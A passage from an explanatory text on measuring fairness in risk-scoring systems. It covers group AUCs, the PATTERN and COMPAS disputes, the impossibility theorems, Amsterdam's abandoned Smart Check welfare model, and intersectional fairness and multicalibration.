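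The line between low and medium risk matters most. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's watchdog, eligible prisoners can earn credits towards an earlier transfer out of prison, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied. People at minimum or low risk can also earn up to 15 days of credit for every 30 days, instead of 10.

In a 2020 report quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool", citing "nearly equal" AUCs for different racial groups. It also moved the thresholds several times, and said one set of changes was partly meant to reduce racial and ethnic disparities in the risk levels. Moving a threshold doesn't change any AUC, so the department was trying to fix a disparity that the AUCs it cited could not have shown. In later reports, the department acknowledged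 that AUC is "less useful" for judging a tool's accuracy in practice, but it continued to compare AUCs by race.

The most recent revalidation, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year ending September 2019. PATTERN was not used until January 2020, so the researchers calculated these people's scores afterwards from prison records.

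The general scales had almost identical AUCs, 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women. When medium and high risk both count as flagged, the false positive rate was 29% for men and 11% for women, and the true positive rate was 70% for men and 36% for women. Each sex has its own scale and thresholds, and AUC does not reflect where those thresholds fall.

The results for men on the general scale also varied by race and ethnicity:

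| Men | AUC | Rearrested or returned | Rated medium or high | False positive rate | Reoffending compared with white men with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.799 | 43% | 38% | 19% | – |
| Black | 0.753 | 50% | 59% | 41% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 0.768 | 42% | 39% | 23% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 0.734 | 72% | 65% | 41% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 0.860 | 28% | 26% | 12% | 9.3 points lower |

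These AUCs are not especially close, but even the groups with the closest ones have very different error rates. The AUCs for Black and Hispanic men differ by only 0.015, yet among men who stayed out of trouble, PATTERN would have rated 41% of Black men and 23% of Hispanic men as medium or high risk.

The last column concerns calibration. Black men were less likely to be rearrested or returned to custody than white men with the same score, so the general scale overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's. The violent scale understated Black men's relative risk by 4.9 points. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, describes such differences as a form of racial bias and as its main concern about PATTERN. Its consultants found similar results when they ran the same test on the tool's original 2019 dataset, so the problem already existed when the department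 called the tool neutral.

PATTERN's general scale had similar AUCs for Black women (0.783) and white women (0.775). Black women were less likely to reoffend (27% against 34%), but PATTERN would have rated slightly more of them as medium or high risk (21% against 20%). Among women with the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women.

The revalidation does not report cross-group AUCs, even though about 68% of the pairs behind the overall AUC for men compare men from different groups. It does report the number of men at each of four risk levels, which allows a rough calculation with ties counted as half. Black men who reoffended outranked white men who did not in 84% of pairs, while white men who reoffended outranked Black men who did not in only 63%. The AUCs within each group, calculated from the same four levels, are much closer to each other,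 at 0.77 for white men and 0.73 for Black men.

The National Institute of Justice replies that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, and that different false positive rates may reflect differences between the groups rather than bias in the tool. This caution is reasonable for the false positive rates and the cross-group figures, as the example with two exact scores showed. It doesn't explain the last column of the table, because that column compares men with the same score.

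### Allegheny County's screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. Its AUC was reportedly 0.77 for non-Black children and 0.74 for Black children.

If those figures are right, the scores are informative for both groups but rank Black children slightly less accurately. Without the margins of error, it is hard to say whether the 0.03 gap reflects more than chance.

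The figures don't show how often the tool wrongly marks Black families as high risk. Suppose the scores in each group follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for children who would be removed and one for children who would not, and that the county's threshold flags 20% of the non-Black children who would never be removed. If Black children who would never be removed have the same average score as those non-Black children, the threshold flags 20% of them too. If every Black child's score is half a standard deviation higher than in the first case, it flags 37%. The AUC for Black children is 0.74 in both cases. To find out which case is closer to the truth, the county would need error rates at the thresholds it uses and a calibration check for each group.

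### What group AUCs are good for

Group AUCs are still useful in an evaluation. They don't depend on a threshold, so they remain valid when an agency changes its thresholds, as the Justice Department did. They also don't depend directly on base rates, which often differ between groups.

They can also show what kind of repair a system needs. In the first example, B's scores were random, so no threshold would help, and the developer would need better data or a different model. In the example with eight people, subtracting 0.3 from B's scores would remove every error, because the ranking within each group was already perfect. (Whether an agency may lawfully adjust scores by group is a separate question.) An evaluator who looked only at false positive rates could mistake one problem for the other.

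Overall AUC is nearly useless for spotting weak ranking within a small group. Native American men had the lowest AUC of any group on PATTERN's general scale for men, but pairs in which both men were Native American made up only 0.13% of the total. If the scores had ranked these men at random among themselves and every other pair had stayed the same, the overall AUC would have fallen by about 0.0003 from 0.775.

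However, a lower AUC for one group doesn't always mean that the model works worse for that group. In the example with two exact scores, the AUC is 0.72 in A and 0.63 in B, although each score means the same thing in both groups. B's AUC is lower because most of its members score 50%, and even an exact score of 50% can't separate those who will have the outcome from those who won't. A narrow spread of scores can also lower a group's AUC, because there are smaller differences by which to rank its members. This may explain part of the gaps in PATTERN, where Black and Native American men had the lowest AUCs and the narrowest spread of scores, with standard deviations of 19.6 and 18.7 points, compared with 24.5 for white men. An evaluator should check how each group's scores are distributed before concluding that a model works worse for one group. AUCs are also noisy when groups are small.

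### Newer ways to take AUC apart

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) recommends arranging all the within-group and cross-group AUCs in a grid, so that a lender or bank can see which combinations are weak. The paper describes its decomposition as the first of its kind, but Kallus and Zhou published the same identity in 2019. The grid is still useful with many groups, because even five groups have 5 within-group AUCs and 20 cross-group ones.

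The direction of each comparison is easy to confuse. In an invented credit example, Sudjianto and Liu discuss a figure of 0.60. By their definition, it compares seniors who have the outcome with young adults who don't, but they interpret it as a comparison with young adults who do. Anyone publishing such a grid should state who is being compared with whom.

They also suggest reporting the *Brier score* for each group. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The overall Brier score weights each group by its number of people, not its number of pairs, so a group with 10% of the population has 10% of the weight instead of about 1%. However, the score can look good simply because the outcome is rare. If 1% of a group have the outcome, giving everyone in it a predicted probability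 of 1% produces a Brier score of about 0.01, even though the predictions don't distinguish those who have the outcome from those who don't.

All of these methods require someone to name the groups first. In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) try to find where a classifier performs poorly without naming groups in advance. For each person, they calculate a local AUC that gives more weight to people similar to that person. Each weight is (1 − *d*)¹⁵, where *d* is the average difference between the two people, on a scale from 0 to 1, across characteristics such as age, sex and education. Someone who differs by 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.21, and someone who differs by 0.3 gets less than 0.005. The weight of a pair is the product of its two members' weights. They then train a second model to learn which characteristics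 go with a low local AUC, and use its predictions to split the population into halves with lower and higher predicted local AUC.

They tested the method on PREVENT, a model that American doctors use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. In survey data held back for testing, they report an AUC of 0.78 for the weaker half and 0.88 for the stronger half. The interval reported for the first figure, 0.69 to 0.77, doesn't contain it, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

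The researchers also applied the same split to 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reported AUCs of 0.76 and 0.71. If these are in the same order as the earlier figures, PREVENT ranked people better in the half where it was supposed to be weaker. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low local AUC can come from the makeup of the sample rather than the model. A weak spot found this way is a reason to investigate further, preferably with data from the population where the system will be used.

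## Fairness criteria and why they conflict

The National Institute of Justice defended PATTERN by arguing that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. Researchers have proved several versions of this claim, each with its own conditions. People who leave out those conditions can use the claim to excuse almost any gap between groups, including gaps that better data or a different threshold would close.

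### Five criteria

Suppose a system scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and the people it flags face an unwelcome investigation. The outcome it predicts has a base rate of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In each group, the system flags 70% of the people with the outcome, and 60% of the people it flags have the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the outcome, flagged | 350 | 210 |
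| Without the outcome, flagged | 233 | 140 |
| With the outcome, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Without the outcome, not flagged | 267 | 560 |

*Equal flagging rates* (or "demographic parity") means the system flags the same share of each group. Here it flags 58% of A and 35% of B. This criterion addresses the complaint that officials scrutinize a group too much, regardless of its members' records. It is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on the outcome, so evaluators can still use it when nobody trusts the outcome data. In hiring, where being selected is good, evaluators often express it as a disparate impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group.

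*Equal false positive rates* requires that innocent people have the same chance of being flagged whichever group they belong to. Here, an innocent person has a 47% chance of being flagged in A and a 20% chance in B.

*Equal false discovery rates* means that the same share of flagged people in each group do not have the outcome. The example meets this criterion because the share is 40% in both groups. If the rates differed, a flag would be weaker evidence against members of one group, and they could object to an investigator who treated all flags alike. Researchers often call this criterion "predictive parity" and state it in terms of *positive predictive value* (PPV), or precision, which is the share of flags that are correct.

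*Equal false positive shares* compares the percentage of all members of each group who are wrongly flagged, which is 23% in A and 14% in B. This criterion addresses a community's complaint about how many of its members go through needless investigations. Because the denominator includes guilty people, it measures the burden on the group rather than the risk to an innocent member.

*Calibration within groups* applies to the scores rather than the flags, and requires them to be calibrated in each group separately. It addresses the complaint of someone whose score overstates their risk compared with people in another group, as PATTERN's general scale did for Black men compared with white men. Some researchers require only that a given score correspond to the same observed rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score.

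Calibration doesn't guarantee equal false discovery rates. In the earlier example with two exact scores, 80 of A's 100 members scored 10% and the rest scored 50%, while the proportions were reversed in B. If an agency flagged everyone who scored at least 10%, it would flag everyone in both groups, and 82% of the flags in A would be wrong, compared with 58% in B.

When being flagged brings help instead of an investigation, the people with the strongest complaint are usually those the system misses. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) therefore asks its developers to decide whether an intervention is punitive or assistive before they choose a criterion. (The handbook confusingly uses the name "Positive Predictive Value" for the flagging rate.)

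### How base rates force a gap

The example has equal true positive rates and equal false discovery rates, but very different false positive rates. A short calculation shows why.

In a group of N people with base rate p, N × p people have the outcome, and the system flags N × p × TPR of them. These are the true positives. Since they make up a share PPV of all flags, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive. That gives N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives:

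FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

With a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.47. A base rate of 0.3 gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 0.20. Changing the model or threshold can't change these false positive rates if the PPV and TPR stay the same.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to prove that if the base rates of two groups differ, a system cannot have equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates in both groups at a given threshold. The result also requires that some flags are wrong. If every flag is right, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so the conflict disappears.

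An agency can still equalise any two of the three. Suppose it investigates only a random three in seven of the people flagged in A. A's false positive rate falls from 47% to 20%, the same as B's, and the false discovery rate remains 40% in both groups. But the agency now catches only 30% of the people in A with the outcome, compared with 70% in B. A child protection agency that did this would miss 70% of the endangered children in A.

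The two criteria based on false positives also conflict with each other. The false positive share is (1 − p) × FPR, so a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would produce shares of 10% in A and 14% in B.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool developed by Northpointe that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

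Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that high-risk ratings were right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Academic critics of ProPublica's analysis added that COMPAS was well calibrated by race. ProPublica had focused on a different measure, how often people who did not reoffend were rated high-risk.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. According to the records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, the equation implies that a tool with equal PPVs and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The gap ProPublica found was somewhat larger because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants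 who reoffended than of the white defendants who did. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but a large gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

A gap in false positive rates can cause harm even when a score satisfies predictive parity. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties then equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With false positive rates of 47% and 20% and penalties a year apart, members of A who would not reoffend would serve about three months longer on average than those in the other group. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question, and neither ProPublica's figures nor Northpointe's are enough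 to settle it. The calculation also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, though an arrest record is an imperfect guide to who committed a crime.

### The same conflict without a threshold

The conflict remains when an agency gives officials scores instead of flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

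Their proof rests on adding up scores. If scores are calibrated, the total of all scores in a group equals the number of people with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then, for a group with base rate p:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation must hold for both groups' base rates. A base rate of 0.5 gives y = 1 − x, and a base rate of 0.3 gives y = 1 − 2.33x. Both are true only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means everyone without the outcome scores 0% and everyone with it scores 100%.

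In the example with two exact scores, the scores are calibrated in both groups, but average scores still differ between the groups among people with the same outcome. People without the outcome average 15% in group A and 38% in group B, while people with the outcome average 32% and 48%, respectively.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a system comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The same limits apply whether software estimates the risks or a caseworker does it in her head. The paper doesn't recommend which condition to give up.

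### Can equal error rates do harm?

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues reached a similar impossibility result in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), and favoured applying one threshold to everyone. They argued that, if scores are accurate, this policy prevents the most harm for a given number of detentions. Equalising error rates usually requires different thresholds for different groups, so officials detain some people while releasing others who are more dangerous. In later work, Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that equalising error rates can hurt the groups it is supposed to protect.

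To illustrate the objection with the two exact scores, suppose an agency flags everyone who scores 50%. The false positive rate is 12% in A and 69% in B. To lower B's rate to 12%, the agency would have to flag only 14 of the 80 people in B who scored 50%. This would spare 33 people without the outcome but miss 33 people with it. If the outcome is serious harm to a child, and the agency considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, B's families end up much worse off. The agency could instead raise A's rate to 69% by flagging 52 people who scored only 10%, but that would not help B.

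The same researchers also object that a group's false positive rate depends on how many low-risk people are in it. If B gained 100 people who had almost no chance of the outcome and whom the system never flagged, its false positive rate would fall from 69% to 25%, even though the system would treat everyone already in B the same as before.

The worry about harm has some experimental support. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) studies reweighting, a common way of making models fairer. Reweighting changes how much each training record counts, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. If two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, people with the outcome count 0.83 each in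 the first group and 1.25 each in the second, while people without it count 1.25 and 0.83. The model then learns as if the base rate were 50% in both groups.

Across 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between groups, but partly by missing more people in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a 20% minority, the share of its cases that were missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed people per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulations assume accurate outcome data, and Ionescu and colleagues accept that reweighting may help where a minority's cases go unrecorded.

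In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed equalising both true and false positive rates across groups, and argued that this gives the decision-maker a reason to improve its predictions. Under this rule, an agency that predicts badly for one group gets worse results overall, and can respond by collecting better data. The argument is reasonable where better data exist, though people in the group may be worse off until the agency collects them.

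The case for a single threshold also assumes accurate scores. If officials have recorded too many offences in one group, a system with a single threshold carries their error into its decisions. Even an agency that refuses to equalise error rates has good reason to publish them. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration clearly crucial but say a tool's failure to meet the other conditions may still matter.

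How much the objection matters depends on who is harmed by missed cases. If the 33 missed people are endangered children in B, equalising the rates hurts B. If they are people who received too much in benefits, the public bears most of the cost, while 33 honest members of B avoid an investigation. The objection is therefore much weaker for benefit checks than for child protection or violent crime.

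### Amsterdam chooses a criterion

Amsterdam ran into these conflicts while trying hard to be fair. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them.

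Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account of how the model worked. Lighthouse is an investigative newsroom, and the city ran tests on its behalf and shared the totals. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which is designed to let staff see how each piece of information affects a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications scoring above 0.56 were flagged for further investigation. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry for the system, an employee first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating.

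The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of the benefit population. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

Amsterdam chose equal false positive shares as its fairness criterion because being investigated for no reason is harmful, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected equal false discovery rates because it thought they measured how efficient the model's predictions were rather than how the system affected vulnerable groups. The City of Amsterdam's handbook also mentions that calculating the share requires only the number of wrongly flagged people and the size of the group, so the city would not need to know how many unflagged applications had problems.

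Under this choice, honest applicants face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged if their group has a higher base rate, because an equal share of wrongful flags falls on fewer honest people.

### The first model

The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results by nationality were:

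| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

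These figures also imply the base rates, meaning the share of each group that needed investigating. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those who did not need investigating, so about 40% of the group did not need investigating and 60% did. The same calculation gives a base rate of 47% for Dutch applicants. If the two groups had equal true positive and false discovery rates, these base rates would make the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants 1.67 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70. The match is this close partly by coincidence, because two other differences between the groups nearly cancelled out. The model caught more of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigating (59% against 44%), which raised the ratio, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were also more often right, which lowered it.

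Lighthouse Reports defines the false positive share and the false positive rate separately but sometimes calls the share a rate when discussing the city's results. The distinction matters because the two measures show gaps of different sizes for the same model. Among all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The 30% figure corresponds to the city's criterion.

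Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Amsterdam also tested its existing process and found that caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city then reweighted its training data by nationality. Among applications that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to the rest. It did the opposite among applications that had not needed investigating. These adjustments go in the same directions as those in the standard method that Ionescu and colleagues tested, which pushes a model towards equal flagging rates. Amsterdam had chosen a different criterion, though flagging fewer non-Western applicants would usually reduce their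 share of wrongful flags as well.

On the test data, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children.

In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, whose members included benefit recipients, had called for the project to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for narrower groups such as migrant women.

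Amsterdam used the reweighted model on real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though city sources say the pilot began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and the share of investigations that were justified barely improved.

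The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, so Lighthouse's account, which uses totals supplied by the city, is more persuasive. But those totals are also open to question, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

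In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. After it was cancelled, applicants went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

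### What the theorems explain about Smart Check

The theorems show that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once, but several can still be reduced together. They do not show that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, as Lighthouse Reports suggests when it compares the trade-offs to a game of whack-a-mole.

Suppose the system had started with 350 false positives in group A instead of 233, and better data then removed the extra 117. Every gap between groups A and B would narrow or stay the same. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 50 points to 27, in flagging rates from 35 to 23, in false positive shares from 21 to 9, and in false discovery rates from 10 to zero. The true positive rates would stay equal.

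Lighthouse also claims, more specifically, that narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, flagging rates or both. The random three in seven is a counterexample, because it closed the gap in false positive rates, left the false discovery rates equal and narrowed the gap in flagging rates from 23 points to 10. The drawback appeared in the true positive rates instead.

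The theorems help explain what happened when Amsterdam reweighted its data. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. A model that flags fewer non-Dutch applicants will tend to keep the stronger cases, so the false discovery gap will tend to widen. Because the base rates differed so much, some conflict between fairness criteria was unavoidable. The theorems don't explain the result for parents, because neither covers what happens to one group when a developer adjusts a model for another.

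The theorems also don't explain the reversal in the pilot. The city's chosen measure was nearly equal across groups in the test data but unequal in live use, and no impossibility result prevents a single measure from being equal in both.

A change in the applicants is one possible cause of the reversal. The training data came from past investigations, while the pilot covered all incoming applications, far fewer of which were likely to need investigating. But lower base rates alone would not have reversed the bias. Suppose the reweighted model had wrongly flagged 12% of each group in the test data. With base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, the false positive rates would have been 30% and 23%. If those rates had carried over to a population in which only 7% of each group needed investigating, the model would have wrongly flagged 28% of all non-Dutch applicants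 and 21% of all Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants would still have been worse off. For the bias to reverse, something else had to change, such as the characteristics of honest applicants in each group or how strictly reviewers judged their files.

Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low for the pilot because the model was trained on data in which problems were common. That would explain why the model flagged too many people. Raising the threshold would have reduced that number, but it may not have removed the bias, because moving a threshold can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on how each group's scores are distributed.

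The reversal may also have been partly chance. Lighthouse gives no margins of error, and 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, then "22% more likely" means it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. The 95% confidence interval would run from 8% less likely to 61% more likely. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would run from about 1% to 47% more likely, which barely excludes no difference.

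With a 10% share for men, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 6,400 applications. If the pilot lasted three months, the city would have collected roughly that many in the 12 months de Koning wanted. Amsterdam could have gathered them without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes by scoring applications in the background while caseworkers made the decisions and having experts check the model's flags, as it had before the pilot.

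## Choosing subgroups and measuring them reliably

Hans de Zwart warned Amsterdam that balancing its data by nationality might not protect narrower groups such as migrant women. The same problem can arise wherever evaluators check one trait at a time. Suppose 400 people apply for a benefit, 100 from each combination of sex and ethnic group, and the system approves only men from group 1 and women from group 2:

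| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Group 2 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system rejected every woman in group 1 and every man in group 2, but its approval rate is the same for men and women, and the same for the two ethnic groups. A report with one table by sex and another by ethnicity would therefore show disparate impact ratios of 1.

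In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) name this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. Error rates can mislead in the same way. If half the people in each combination of sex and ethnic group are entitled to the benefit, the system approves 50% of the unentitled people of each sex and each ethnic group, but either none or all of those in each combination.

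Similar gaps can arise unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found them after training models on real data with standard methods. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making models fairer, including reweighting, often passed tests on single traits but left substantial gaps between *intersectional subgroups*, which combine traits.

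### Searching for the worst-treated group

An auditor can easily check four combinations of traits, but the number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. If each trait has two values, and a group can specify either value or ignore the trait, ten traits define about 59,000 groups and 18 define about 387 million. An auditor also can't demand equal error rates for every conceivable set of people, because the people an imperfect system gets wrong are themselves a set, with an error rate of 100%. The auditor therefore has to choose a class of groups that are simple to describe, such as all combinations of recorded traits.

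In Kearns and colleagues' version of the problem, the auditor sees each person's protected traits, the decision and the true outcome, but not necessarily the system's other inputs. The auditor must either find a group that the system treats too differently or report that there is none. A group counts as a violation if:

share of the population in the group × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate > γ

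Here γ is a tolerance chosen in advance. When the rate is a false positive rate, the share includes only group members who did not have the outcome. In the four-cell case, the score for each combination is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population keeps chance results for a few people from being flagged, but it also gives small groups weak protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can have a gap of at most 2 percentage points, while a group that makes up 2% can have a gap of up to 50 percentage points.

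Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance even when no rule may be perfect. In the four-cell case, a random guess about who gets the benefit is right half the time, while the rule "approved if a man from group 1, otherwise rejected" is right for 75% of applicants. The two problems are equally hard because every group with an unusual approval rate gives a rule that beats chance, and vice versa.

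Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can find these rules quickly in every dataset, even when the groups are simple combinations of traits. The four-cell case suggests why. Neither sex nor ethnicity alone helps predict approval, so a search that adds one trait at a time has no basis for choosing the first one.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary learning methods may do well on a particular dataset. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for violations in a dataset on communities and crime that had 18 protected attributes, and trained models that roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of groups while still making useful predictions. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) note that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general problem, though some exist for certain groups when the data follow bell-shaped distributions.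 Yes-or-no traits such as sex don't follow such distributions.

If a search finds a badly treated group, anyone with the data can confirm it by counting, but such a group may still exist even when the search finds none.

### Multicalibration

Auditors can also apply the idea to scores. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues consider a community in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to. A score of 50% for everyone is calibrated for the community as a whole. If the outcome is repaying a loan, this score disadvantages those who are certain to repay, even when the lender's records would distinguish them from the others.

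Their remedy, *multicalibration*, is defined for a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A scoring system is multicalibrated if, for every group in the collection and every score v, the average true probability of the outcome among members who received v is within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group, because some scores may go to very few people.

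A simple loop produces such scores. It sorts people into narrow bands by score, then compares each group's average score with its observed rate within each band. When the two differ by more than the tolerance, it adds the difference to the score of everyone in that group and band. It repeats this until no sufficiently large group needs correcting.

For example, suppose 1,000 people score 20% and 200 of them have the outcome, so the score is correct on average. But 100 of the 1,000 are women over 60, and 35 of those women have the outcome, so the loop raises their scores to 35%. Of the other 900 people, 165 have the outcome, or about 18%, which is close enough to 20% if the tolerance is 5 points.

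The loop eventually finishes, even though groups overlap and correcting the scores of older women might make the scores of disabled people less accurate. The proof uses the squared difference between each person's score and true probability, added up over everyone. Correcting n people by an average error of d reduces this total by n × d², which is 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 for the older women. If the loop corrects at least 50 people at a time, by at least 5 points, each correction reduces the total by at least 50 × 0.05² = 0.125. If 1,000 people all start with a score of 50%, the total is at most 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, so the loop makes at most 2,000 corrections.

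That calculation assumes the loop uses each group's true rate. When rates are estimated from a sample, the loop can treat noise as error, especially since earlier results determine which groups it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this problem with a technique from privacy research. The sample size they need grows slowly with the number of groups, but it increases by a factor of about 2.8 when the size of the smallest group is halved and about 45 when the tolerance is halved.

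Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, because each correction moves scores closer to the truth on average. However, it can't fix outcomes that officials recorded wrongly, or distinguish people whose records are identical. Like ordinary calibration, it usually leaves error rates unequal between groups whose base rates differ. An agency that wants equal error rates can adjust its thresholds afterwards. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows how to do this for several fairness criteria with only one adjustable number per group, even when groups overlap.

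### Does it help in practice?

Ordinary calibration often gives a developer most of the benefit of multicalibration. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets, in which models that were already well calibrated tended to be relatively multicalibrated too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that in some of these tests, ordinary calibration beat setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. One likely reason is that setting data aside leaves less for training the model.

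Newer methods have done better. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta uses in hundreds of its models. Engineers had struggled to define the groups they wanted to protect, so MCGrad requires users to supply only a list of traits. It trains decision trees on those traits and the current score to find where the score is wrong, corrects it, and repeats until predictions on held-out data stop improving.

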